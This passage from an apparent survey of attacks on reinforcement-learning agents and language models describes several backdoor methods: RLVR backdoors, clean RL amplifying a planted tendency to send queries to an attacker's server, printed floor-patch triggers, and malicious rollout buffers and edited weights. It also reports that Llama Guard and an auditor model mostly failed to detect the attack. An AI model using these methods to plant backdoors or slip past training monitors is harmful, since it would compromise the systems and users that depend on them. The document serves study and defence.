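Guo and colleagues also compared this backdoor with one planted by supervised fine-tuning, using 200 poisoned examples for each on a 3-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned backdoor worked better on requests like those in training (79% against 69%) but much worse on new kinds of harmful task (39% against 82%). Two defences designed for backdoors reduced the fine-tuned one to 29% and 24%, but left the RLVR one at 57% and 61%. A defence that works against backdoors planted at one training stage may therefore fail against those planted at another. One weakness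 of the RLVR backdoor is that its trigger, a long set of instructions, is easier to spot than a single word.

### Clean training that strengthens a backdoor

In all these experiments the attacker poisoned something that the reward-based training used. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker may only need to poison an earlier stage. The poisoning gives the model a very slight tendency to send users' questions to a server the attacker controls, which returns correct answers. During reinforcement learning with clean data and untampered rewards, answers that use the server score higher than the model's own attempts, so GRPO reinforces the tendency.

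A very rare behaviour can be enough. In one of their set-ups, each training step produced 64 answers in groups of four, so a model that contacts the server once in 1,000 answers would do so about once every 16 steps. If that answer is the only correct one in its group, its advantage is 1.73.

The tests used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one version, the model could contact the server on any prompt. In the other, it was meant to do so only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The table gives the share of answers in which the model contacted the server.

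| | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0–0.2% | 0–0.2% |
| Afterwards, training prompts | nearly 100% | about 98% |
| Afterwards, new prompts | about 20% | about 13% |
| Trigger version, with the trigger | about 30% | about 73% |
| Trigger version, without it | 0% | about 7% |

The server could also change the model's answers even when the model no longer contacted it. The server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its own answers, and Qwen3-8B learned to copy the recommendation. On 103 new questions about printers, the share of answers mentioning that brand rose from 7% to 68%. In a similar test with program code, the share of insecure answers rose from 6% to 72%. Prompt injection normally affects only the session in which the model reads the hostile text, but here training made its effects permanent. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to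 copy the advertisement but kept sending questions to the server.

The attack works only under demanding conditions: the model must have internet access during training, the server must stay online, and the attacker must be able to guess many of the training tasks. In the experiments, the server held the correct answer to every training and test question, which favoured the attacker. When the researchers planted a weaker backdoor, reinforcement learning failed to strengthen it. They report that 2% of the data in that run was poisoned, but write elsewhere that all their runs used less than 1%, so the minimum share needed is unclear.

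Existing safety tools did poorly at detecting the attack. Llama Guard, a program that looks for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 training transcripts, none of them for contacting the server. A language model acting as an auditor flagged 22, one of them correctly. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably detect the attack, and they recommend monitoring tool calls during training and testing models again afterwards. Blocking outside connections during training would remove a condition the attack needs. Chu gives a theorem that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another, but it doesn't apply to this backdoor, which is stored in the model's weights and becomes visible when the model uses a tool.

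### What carries over from older research

Reward poisoning also applies to language models, but less directly. An attacker on a Q-learning agent could falsify each reward, whereas a dishonest annotator has to corrupt a reward model and hope that this changes the policy as intended. The server in Lai and colleagues' attack is closer to the poisoned environments that Rakhsha and colleagues studied, since the attacker leaves the reward function unchanged and controls what an action leads to.

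Backdoor attacks also apply to language models, and it is still difficult to get the policy to try the target action. Backdoors don't always depend on rewards, even in control agents. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that changing the rewards made almost no difference to backdoors in agents that use language-model-style networks to imitate recorded behaviour. Attacks also still transfer between models to some extent. Rando and Tramèr cite work showing that jailbreak prompts optimised on open models can work on closed ones.

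Small-norm perturbations mostly don't carry over to language models. An attacker can shift a pixel or a speed reading by ε, but can't change a word by a small fraction. Counting changed words would give a kind of L₀ limit, but an attacker who writes a whole web page for an agent to read has no original text to stay close to. Certificates such as CROP, which cover perturbations below a certain norm, therefore don't protect against prompt injection. They could still be relevant for models that accept images. Among the older categories, the adversarial policy is most similar to indirect injection, because in both cases the attacker works through something the victim is supposed to observe.

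Some researchers consider the two fields separate. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that security surveys from before language models apply only to symbolic agents (programs that follow explicit rules) and don't address prompt injection or the misuse of tools. Chu adds that a document an agent finds in a web search could corrupt its long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. The closest older case is the DQN's experience memory, but false entries there do harm only through further training, whereas a language-model agent can read a false note and act on it.

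The argument is convincing for attacks on finished systems. A Go program has no instructions for an attacker to override, and none of the older surveys would help a company protect an assistant that reads its customers' email. The argument is much weaker for attacks on training. The surveys of deep reinforcement learning cover neural networks, not symbolic agents, and their questions about who controls the rewards, the environment and the starting policy apply directly to RLHF and RLVR.

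## Placing an attack in the surveys' taxonomies

The surveys classify attacks for different purposes. The same attack may be classified as an attack on rewards in one survey and a violation of integrity in another, and be outside the scope of a third. The table compares eleven surveys. The years are either a stated search period or publication dates. Under "Mathematics", "low" means little beyond standard definitions, "medium" means some formal modelling, and "high" means the classification rests on a formal model.

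| Survey | Scope | Years | Sorted mainly by | Attacks in training | Attacks at deployment | Defences | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Predictive and generative AI | 2025 | System type, life-cycle stage, goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Tekeste and colleagues | Machine learning in general | 2002–2026 | Life-cycle stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Behzadan and Munir | Deep reinforcement learning | 2017–2018 | Phase and point of attack | Yes | Yes | A few | Medium |
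| Ilahi and colleagues | Deep reinforcement learning | 2020, with attacks from 2017 on | State, action, reward, model | Yes | Yes | Five classes | Low |
| Wu and colleagues | Deep reinforcement learning | 2021–2025, with older work | The same four targets | Yes | Yes | Five classes | Low |
| Schott and colleagues | Deep reinforcement learning | 2024, since revised | Observation or dynamics | Only as a defence | Yes | Mainly adversarial training | High |
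| Standen and colleagues | Systems with several agents | 2010–2023 | Attack vector | No | Yes | Seven kinds | High |
| Demontis and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, especially for driving | 2022, since revised | Threat and matching defence | Yes | Yes | 37 methods | Low |
| Lei and colleagues | Security and privacy of reinforcement learning | 2023 | Part of the MDP | Yes | Yes | Mostly for privacy | Medium |
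| Mo and colleagues | Security and privacy of deep reinforcement learning | 2024 | Technique | Yes | Yes | Yes, including privacy | Medium |
| Chu | Language-model agents | 2026 | Layer and timescale | Partly | Yes | Yes | Medium |

The two most mathematical surveys leave out attacks on training, so a reader who wants a formal account of poisoning has to read individual papers.

### Different words for the same thing

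Ilahi and colleagues write "inference-time" in their text and "test-time" in their table. Researchers who study teams often say "execution", as in "centralised training with decentralised execution". All three terms mean deployment time. "Test" can mislead, because developers also test a policy before they release it, and Tekeste and colleagues treat that evaluation as a separate stage.

The word "state" causes more confusion. Ilahi and colleagues use "attack on the state" for a false camera image, a moved obstacle or poisoned training data. Schott and colleagues reserve "state" for the real situation, so they class a false image as an attack on the observation. In the state-adversarial MDP of Zhang and colleagues, despite its name, the adversary changes only observations.

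The surveys use "environment" just as loosely. Wu and colleagues count altered rewards and noisy observations as attacks on the environment, although they also have separate headings for both. To translate between the surveys, a reader can imagine a second, untampered camera next to the agent's own. If that camera would also show the change, the attacker has changed the environment; if not, only the observation.

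### Six questions for any paper

1. When does the attacker act? Note the attacker's first change, and separately when the harm appears.
2. Which element changes? It may be the observation, environment, action, reward, stored experience, training software or policy. If the attacker enters at one point and corrupts another, note both.
3. What does the attacker know about the agent, and what about the environment?
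4. What access does the attack need, and what is its budget? The algorithm may need more than the stated threat model allows, so check both.
5. What is the goal? The attacker may want a lower return, one particular action, a whole new policy or a stolen copy.
6. Is the harm immediate or delayed?

Different surveys help with different questions. Ilahi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues sort attacks by the second question, and Schott and colleagues do so more exactly for attacks at deployment time. Behzadan and Munir separate the two kinds of knowledge in the third question. NIST's list of capabilities helps with the fourth, and Demontis and colleagues' seven goals help with the fifth. Chu's timescales are the closest match for the sixth, but they cover only language-model agents.

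### Rewards that resist poisoning

Most papers on reward poisoning show that some attack works. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, asked when an attack can't work without large changes to the rewards. Their agent learns over T episodes. The attacker sees every state, action and reward, and can replace the reward before the agent receives it. The attacker succeeds if the agent follows the target policy in all but a share of episodes that shrinks to zero as T grows, and the total size of the reward changes grows more slowly than T.

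They study linear MDPs, in which each pair of state and action has a list of features φ(s, a). The reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a) · θ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them. The attacker looks for false weights θ† that meet three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, its action has a Q-value at least ε higher than any other action's.
- The rewards for the target policy's actions stay as they were.
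- The weights stay within a size limit.

Here ε is a gap between Q-values, not a budget. A standard optimisation program finds the largest possible ε, and the attack is possible exactly when that value is positive. The second condition keeps the total intervention small, because the attacker has to intervene only when the agent departs from the target policy.

A car with a single decision shows how an attack can be impossible. Accelerating has the features (1, 0), braking has (0, 1) and coasting has (½, ½). Whatever weights the attacker chooses, the reward for coasting is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. The largest ε is therefore 0, and the attacker can't teach the car to coast with little manipulation. The attacker can still teach it to accelerate by lowering the second weight, which makes both braking and coasting worse. An environment's robustness therefore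 also depends on the target policy.

In Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' paper, a "white-box" attacker knows the environment's rewards and transitions, while a black-box attacker has to estimate them. Behzadan and Munir would call the white-box attacker's knowledge perfect information. Under several further conditions, including a particular type of learning algorithm, the black-box attack's cost grows at most roughly as T^¾, where T is the number of episodes, so 16 times as many episodes raise this limit about eightfold. If the black-box method finds no attack, a different method might still find one.

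They tested the theory on Half-Cheetah, Mountain Car and Pendulum. Because these tasks aren't linear, the test was applied to a learned linear representation of each. They collected 100 learned environments that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. Judged by the victim's final policy, the attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of the environments classed as vulnerable, depending on the task. It failed in 88% to 93% of those classed as robust, so the test was wrong about up to 12% of them.

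The representation also varies between training runs, so the same task can test as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The researchers acknowledge that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, although they conclude that the test accurately predicts attacks there. The experiments support the theory for learned representations, but a designer can't yet use the test to declare a real task safe.

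### A printed patch on the floor

In TrojDRL, software pasted the trigger into the game frame. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026; not the group that attacked Atari agents in 2017) printed the trigger as a patch and put it on the floor in front of a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot sets its speed and turning rate using an 84 × 84 pixel camera image and 36 laser distance measurements. The attacker can change the image but not the distances, which differ each time the robot meets the patch. A policy that learned to react to one fixed patch may therefore fail to react.

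The DGBA attack starts from a policy that already navigates well. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, generates many patches. The attacker varies their size and brightness, covers parts of some, and pastes them into the 5% of training steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Further training pushes the policy towards a chosen movement whenever a patch is visible. The policy learns to respond to a family of patches, and the attacker prints one of them.

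All training took place in a simulator, and the tests used the real robot. With PPO, the robot made the attacker's chosen movement in 83.5% of trials with the patch. Without the patch, it reached its goal 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. With TRPO, the attack succeeded in 76.3% of trials. Under the same conditions with PPO, the success rate was 57.0% for BadRL, 34.5% for TrojDRL and 21.3% for SleeperNets.

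SleeperNets had succeeded every time in Rathbun and colleagues' simulations, so its result here is a reason not to apply simulated success rates to real robots. The comparison is limited because Huang and colleagues ran the rival attacks themselves, used one kind of robot indoors, and don't report the number of trials. Replacing DGBA's varied patches with a single fixed one cut its success rate to 43.4%, which gives some support to their explanation for its advantage.

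This paper's threat model and algorithm give different answers to the fourth question. In the threat model, the attacker can only add patches to a small part of the training data. In the algorithm, the attacker also separately updates the policy, with an objective that rewards the chosen movement, and uses the policy's gradients to improve the patches. Someone who only supplies data could do neither, so the attack needs control of the training program, which a contractor might have.

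### A malicious component and an edited policy

An attacker may not need to enter the victim's training system. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) follow the software supply chain from public code and ready-made policies to the finished product. They call the earliest compromised stage the "point of infection". If a developer installs a malicious library and later trains with it, the point of infection is the installation.

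The first attack, TrojanentRL, replaces the rollout buffer, the component that stores an agent's recent experience for training. When the malicious version detects white pixels in the corner of the image, it changes observations and rewards. Retraining from scratch doesn't help if the developer reuses the same buffer, because the new policy learns the same backdoor. Replacing the buffer with a clean copy before retraining would prevent this.

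In the second attack, InfrectroRL, the attacker downloads a finished policy, edits its weights and publishes it again under a similar name. This takes no training data. The attacker turns one neuron in the first layer into a switch, with the output

q = max( 0, Σ wₙsₙ + b )

where sₙ are the pixels in the trigger area, between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the weights for all other pixels are 0. The best trigger is white where a weight is positive and black where it is negative. With three pixels and weights of 2, −1 and 2, the trigger is white, black, white, and the sum is 4. If b is −3.9, the switch gives 0.1. If the first pixel is slightly darker, at 0.9, the total is −0.1 and the switch gives 0. One neuron in each later layer amplifies the signal. Three layers that each multiply it by 10 turn 0.1 into 100, enough to force the target action. On ordinary images the switch stays off, and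 the policy acts as if it had lost one neuron per layer.

Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games. With the trigger present, InfrectroRL agents took the target action at least 99% of the time in every game. TrojanentRL agents did so 97% to 100% of the time in three games but only 23% to 31% in the other three. The researchers write that TrojanentRL rivals older attacks. That claim is fair for TrojDRL, but BadRL had a higher success rate than TrojanentRL in five games and the same rate in the sixth.

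How the attacks compare also depends on the attacker's goal. In Space Invaders, TrojanentRL lowered the return by 78% but rarely produced the target action, while InfrectroRL lowered the return by 73% and produced the target action every time. TrojanentRL therefore looks slightly stronger if the attacker wants a low score, but much weaker if the attacker wants a particular action.

SHINE and BIRD, two defences designed for backdoored agents, restored a TrojDRL agent to a score of at least 20 out of 21 in Pong. The InfrectroRL agent still scored about −20 with either defence. The researchers argue that defences based on retraining must fail against TrojanentRL, assuming the defender uses the compromised code.

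### Why backdoors belong to two phases

The table answers the six questions for the four attacks.

| Question | False rewards | Floor patch | Malicious buffer | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the attacker act? | Throughout training | During further training, then at deployment | Before training, then at deployment | After training, then at deployment |
| What changes? | Rewards | Images and training objective, then the floor | Stored observations and rewards, then the image | The policy, then the image |
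| What does the attacker know? | The environment, or an estimate of it | The policy and its training | The library and the form of the images | All the policy's weights |
| Access and budget | Every reward; total change grows more slowly than T | The training program; 5% of steps; one patch | One component; a small trigger | The policy file; one neuron per layer; a small trigger |
| Goal | A chosen policy | A chosen movement | A chosen action | A chosen action |
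| Harm | Builds up during training and lasts | Delayed until the patch appears | Delayed until the trigger appears | Delayed until the trigger appears |

In the last three columns, the attacker has to plant the backdoor and later show the trigger. Neither step does much harm alone, so a survey that assigns each attack to one phase leaves out a necessary step of a backdoor attack. False rewards also do harm after training has ended, but the attacker doesn't have to do anything more at that point.

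The two steps may need different people and different access. One person could publish the malicious buffer, and another could later show the trigger to a robot without knowing anything about its software. For a backdoor, it is therefore best to answer the first four questions twice, once for planting it and once for triggering it. Defenders can check the software and the policy file before deployment or watch for the trigger afterwards, though watching is hard if they don't know what the trigger looks like.

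### Where the surveys would put the three papers

The entries below are inferred from each survey's definitions and its treatment of similar papers.

| Survey | False rewards | Floor patch | Malicious buffer | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | Reward signal | Sensors, then environment | Experience memory | No clear place |
| Ilahi and colleagues | Reward | State | State, perhaps reward | Model |
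| Wu and colleagues | Reward | State | State and reward | Model |
| Schott and colleagues | Excluded | Trigger only | Trigger only | Trigger only |
| Demontis and colleagues | Teach a chosen policy | Plant a backdoor | Plant a backdoor | Plant a backdoor, but after training |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Data poisoning | Backdoor poisoning | Supply-chain attack | Model poisoning, supply-chain attack |

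Ilahi and colleagues would probably put the floor patch under "state" because they file TrojDRL there, as manipulated training data. Wu and colleagues similarly describe MARNet, a backdoor for cooperative teams, under false observations, but their table marks it under state, action and reward.

The patch is also hard to classify in Schott and colleagues' taxonomy. In training, software pastes the patch into the image, which perturbs the observation. On the real floor, a second camera would capture it too, so the attacker has changed the environment. But the patch doesn't affect how the robot moves, and the attack works only through the camera's image. "Observation" therefore describes the mechanism better, although "environment" describes the access the attacker needs.

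The edited weights fit the target "model" well, but they don't fit either of the usual phases, training time and test time, because the attacker acts after the victim's training has ended and before anyone uses the policy. Ilahi and colleagues mention access to a model "during or after training", but their table has columns only for the two usual phases. The malicious buffer doesn't fit these phases either, because the attacker acts before training begins. Both attacks fit NIST's taxonomy better than those of the specialised surveys, even though it covers little reinforcement learning, because it includes control of source code, control of the model and supply-chain attacks.

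The attack by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues belongs under "reward", but their main result fits none of the surveys' classifications well. They found that some combinations of environment and target policy can't be attacked with only a little tampering, and none of the classifications has a column for whether an attack is possible. The closest match is Huang and Zhu's robust region, which Ilahi and colleagues describe in their text but can't show in their table.

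Someone responsible for a robot like the TurtleBot3 could combine several of these schemes. NIST provides a standard name for the attack, backdoor poisoning, and a list of the kinds of access to restrict. Ilahi and colleagues' section on manipulated training data points to earlier backdoors in agents. Demontis and colleagues' table of defences lists one method for backdoors, but doesn't show whether it would work against a varied, printed patch.

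## Checking a survey and choosing what to read

Surveys describe experiments in a sentence or two, so they often leave out the conditions under which a result holds. They also repeat one another's mistakes. Readers can find most of these problems by checking the original papers.

### Tracing one figure

Lin and colleagues report that their enchanting attack, which lures a game-playing agent to a chosen state, succeeded more than 70% of the time. The conditions given for that figure differ depending on where it is reported.

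| Where the figure appears | Success rate | Games | Steps to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, abstract | More than 70% | No limit given | No limit given |
| The same paper, results | More than 70% | "Several", but not Seaquest or Chopper Command | Fewer than 40 |
| The same paper, conclusion | More than 70% | Three of five | 40 |
| Behzadan and Munir (2018) | 70% | Three of five, with "failure" in two | Fewer than 40 |
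| Ilahi and colleagues | 70%, for both attacks in the paper | "Atari games" | No limit given |

Behzadan and Munir kept the limits but overstated how poorly the attack worked in the other two games, where the original says only that it was "less effective". Ilahi and colleagues dropped the limits and applied the figure to the paper's other attack as well. That attack interferes only at critical moments, and the researchers measured it by the reward the agent lost, not by a success rate. The abstract that Lin and colleagues published with the conference version also omits the limits, so anyone who relies on it will make a similar mistake.

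The original paper also leaves questions open. The researchers tried targets 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 and more steps away, so "fewer than 40" means at most 20 steps, but the conclusion includes 40. They started from ten points in each game. If they made one attempt from each point, "more than 70%" means at least eight successes out of ten. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true success rate between about 44% and 97%.

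Neither survey explains what counted as a success. Lin and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the final frame and the target frame, divided it by the image resolution, and counted any result up to 1 as a success. They don't give the pixel scale. On the 0-to-1 scale that the agents used, two 84 × 84-pixel frames are at most 84 apart. Dividing that by 84, or by the 7,056 pixels, gives 1 or less, so every attempt would have succeeded. They must have used a different scale or image size, and without knowing which, a reader can't tell how close the agents came to the target.

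Ilahi and colleagues also give a figure of 70% for Behzadan and Munir's 2017 experiment on Pong. This figure is the share of altered frames that also affected a second network, so the two figures can't be compared.

### Who used whose attack

Ilahi and colleagues wrongly write that Huang and colleagues used the attack from Behzadan and Munir's 2017 paper. In that paper, the attacker trains one network to lose at Pong and another to imitate the victim. While the victim is still learning, the attacker alters each frame so that the imitation rates the losing network's move highest. Huang and colleagues attacked a fully trained agent and used no losing network. They took one FGSM step away from the action the agent rated highest, and they credit Goodfellow and colleagues for the method.

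The mistake probably comes from Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey, which describes Huang and colleagues as applying "the same attack process". That remark is closer to the truth because it concerns white-box attacks with FGSM, which both papers tested. Ilahi and colleagues applied it to the whole attack. Their table also gives the two papers the same four marks for phase and knowledge, including one for black-box attacks during training, which Huang and colleagues did not attempt.

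### Claims to be first

Wu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no comprehensive review, but at least four surveys devoted to attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents and defences against them already existed: those by Behzadan and Munir, Ilahi and colleagues, Demontis and colleagues, and Schott and colleagues. The last even has "Adversarial Attacks and Training" in its title. Wu and colleagues also cite the survey of multi-agent systems by Standen, Kim and Szabo, but only to support the point that attackers can target observations. They could fairly have claimed to cover newer papers than most earlier surveys did.

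They also present their classification as new, although it reuses the four targets of Ilahi and colleagues. Ilahi and colleagues in turn call theirs the first attempt to classify attacks by the components of the learning process, but Behzadan and Munir had done this two years earlier. Behzadan and Munir's classification had no columns for the action or the model.

Other surveys also repeat the rival claims about which study first attacked a trained agent. *Security Matters* (2018), a general survey with a short section on reinforcement learning, does not treat Behzadan and Munir's attack as the first, and it describes the first study in words close to Huang and colleagues' abstract. Wu and colleagues credit Goodfellow and colleagues with first observing how sensitive neural networks are to small input changes, but Szegedy and colleagues had published this a year earlier.

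A reader can check such a claim by searching for the topic together with "survey", "review" or "SoK" and limiting the results to earlier years. It also helps to reread the claim with its qualifications, since it may be true only of one type of agent or one phase of an attack.

### Dates, selection and references

The latest dates in a survey's reference list give a better idea of its cut-off than its year of publication does. A journal may publish a survey two years after the search ended, as with Standen and colleagues, or the authors may keep revising it, as Schott and colleagues have done. Anyone who cites a revised survey should note which version they used.

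How the authors chose their papers also matters. Both Standen and colleagues and Tekeste and colleagues describe their searches, so another researcher can look for gaps. Wu and colleagues call their selection "representative", and Behzadan and Munir warn that theirs may omit recent papers. Counts from these surveys don't measure how common an attack is, because they cover only the papers the authors found. For example, most of the attacks in Ilahi and colleagues' table are on the state, but that doesn't mean a real attacker would prefer that target.

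A survey's references may not support the sentences they follow. Wu and colleagues cite the paper by Zhang and colleagues on learned attackers as a source on attacks on reward functions, but that paper is about false observations. They also write that small changes can cut the accuracy of well-trained agents by 40% to 60% in uncertain, open environments, but the paper they cite is about managing power grids. Two neighbouring entries in their reference list have the same title but different authors, so at least one must be wrong.

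Surveys can also get authors' names wrong, so it is safer to search for a paper by its title. Ilahi and colleagues attribute two attacks on actions to "Yeow et al.", but the lead author is Xian Yeow Lee. Behzadan and Munir credit one detection method to "Liu et al." in the text and "Lin et al." in a table.

### Tables and copied results

A tick in a survey's table often reflects how its authors interpreted a paper. Behzadan and Munir list the attack by Kos and Song under training time, while Ilahi and colleagues list it under deployment time. A reader can settle such a disagreement by finding where the attack starts in the paper's experiment section and checking whether the policy is still changing at that point. Behzadan and Munir themselves write that this attack began after the agent had reached its best performance, which supports Ilahi and colleagues' entry.

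Readers should also check whether a survey's results come from new experiments. Most surveys of attacks on agents copy results from the original papers, so the agents, games and attack budgets may differ between any two results. If the attacks were rerun, the survey should describe the settings and the number of repetitions, and ideally the code should be public. Without these details, it is best to assume that the results were copied, and not to rank methods by them.

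### Software for a first experiment

Schott and colleagues describe seven public tools. Five were designed mainly for supervised learning and two for reinforcement learning.

| Tool | What it offers | Use with agents |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Common gradient attacks, with little for defence or evaluation | Needs changes |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Attacks, defences and evaluation for several kinds of software | Needs changes; no attacks specific to agents |
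| TorchAttacks | Gradient attacks on models written in PyTorch | Attacks only |
| RobustBench | Trained classifiers and a standard test of their robustness | None |
| AttackBench | Comparisons of gradient attacks with equal computing budgets | None |
| Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) | Simulated robots with uncertain physics and hostile disturbances | Built for them |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and dynamics | Built for them |

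Schott and colleagues call ART and RobustBench up to date, and describe RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as promising but less mature. They don't give release dates, and a tool on their list may no longer be maintained. Before choosing one, it is worth checking the date of its latest release and whether its maintainers still answer questions, then installing it alongside current versions of Python and PyTorch and running one of its examples.

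Attack libraries for classifiers can work on a DQN if the user treats each action as a class and each Q-value as that class's raw score. The "correct label" is then the action the agent would have chosen without an attack. Some libraries force every input into the range from 0 to 1, which suits images but would corrupt a robot's readings, many of which are negative.

### Three places to start

The table suggests a route for each of three readers.

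| | New to both fields | Reinforcement learning researcher | Security engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | Behzadan and Munir (2018) | Schott and colleagues | The 2025 NIST taxonomy |
| Sections | 2 and 3, on background and threats | 3 and 4, on definitions and types of attack, then 6, on training | Predictive AI and the index of attacks, then Demontis and colleagues' two tables |
| Original papers | Goodfellow and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues | Pinto and colleagues, both papers by Zhang and colleagues, Gleave and colleagues | Han and colleagues, Kiourti and colleagues, Vyas and colleagues |
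| First experiment | FGSM on Cart-pole | A learned attacker on a walking robot | False rewards in Cart-pole |

Behzadan and Munir's survey is old but short, and it explains clearly where an agent is open to attack. A newcomer can read the original papers before its fourth section, which reviews the experiments, and then look for differences between the two accounts. An engineer protecting a language-model assistant should read NIST's chapter on generative AI instead of the one on predictive AI, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* instead of the survey by Demontis and colleagues.

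#### FGSM on Cart-pole

Atari games are a slow way to begin. Huang and colleagues needed about two days to train each agent on rented machines. Behzadan and Munir's Pong agent won only 51% of games after 16 hours, and took two weeks to pass 80%. A Cart-pole agent receives four readings and chooses between two actions, and usually learns the task in minutes on a laptop. Huang's and Lin's groups both used OpenAI Gym. Its successor, Gymnasium, includes Cart-pole, and Stable-Baselines3 includes a DQN.

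1. Train the agent and record its average return over 100 runs.
2. At each step, convert the Q-values to probabilities with softmax, and compute the gradient of the error measured against the preferred action.
3. Move each reading by ε times its normal standard deviation, in the direction of the gradient's sign. A single ε in raw units would be unfair, because the readings include both positions and speeds.
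4. Give the agent the altered readings, but let the simulator continue from the true state.
5. Repeat with several values of ε, and again with random signs in place of the gradient's.
6. Repeat everything with at least five newly trained agents.

The random signs are the control, and FGSM should lower the return at a smaller ε than they do. If FGSM doesn't lower the return at any ε, the program may not be using the softmax probabilities from step 2.

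#### A learned attacker on a walking robot

A researcher who already trains agents can test how much the choice of attack matters. They can train a PPO agent on Walker2d, freeze it, and measure its return under random noise. They can then train a second PPO agent to feed the first one false observations, as in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, and measure the return again. The two results are better compared as percentage losses than as raw scores, because scores depend on the version of the simulator.

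Schott and colleagues recommend a separate limit for each reading when the readings measure different things. The researcher can train the victim against the attacker, then use RRLS to change the robot's physics and test whether the extra robustness also holds under those changes.

#### False rewards in Cart-pole

A security engineer may learn more from tampering with training. Han and colleagues' attacker flips the sign of some of the rewards that a variant of DQN learns from, changing at most 5% of each batch. The attacker picks the rewards that most affect the network's error. For one transition, that error is

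(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

and its derivative with respect to r is twice the expression in brackets. So the attacker simply picks the transitions that the network currently predicts worst. In a batch of 64, the limit allows three. Behzadan and Munir report that the attack only delayed learning, and that the agent still found the best actions in the end.

The engineer can test whether this holds in Cart-pole by adding a few lines to the training program. The test would compare how long agents take to reach an average return of 475 when trained with true rewards, with three random flips per batch, and with three selected flips per batch. A simple check for invalid reward values would detect every flip in Cart-pole, where every true reward is 1, but none in Pong, where a point is worth 1 or −1.

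### Finding newer work

A survey's reference list leads only to older papers. Readers can find newer ones by looking up the survey in Google Scholar, opening its "Cited by" list and searching within it for a narrower term, such as "reward poisoning". They should also do this for the original paper closest to their question, because researchers who improve an attack usually cite the paper that introduced it and may not cite the survey.

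For example, someone interested in the timing of attacks could start from Lin and colleagues, who attacked 25% of an agent's steps. Sun and colleagues published a later paper on the same problem in 2020. According to Ilahi and colleagues, its attack needed only one step in a driving simulator and two in Pong and Breakout. The reader can then search forward from the 2020 paper in the same way.

Searches should include the surveys' terms for deployment time, as well as "Trojan" for "backdoor" and "corruption" for "poisoning". Some relevant papers don't mention attacks and call their subject "robust reinforcement learning".

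Searching for a defence's name together with "adaptive attack" or "bypass" can turn up attacks that defeat it. In 2025, Wu and colleagues still marked two distillation methods as effective against "generic adversarial attacks". Anyone who looked through the papers citing the original distillation paper would quickly find Carlini and Wagner's attack on distillation, which Behzadan and Munir cited in January 2017 as evidence that distillation was not enough.
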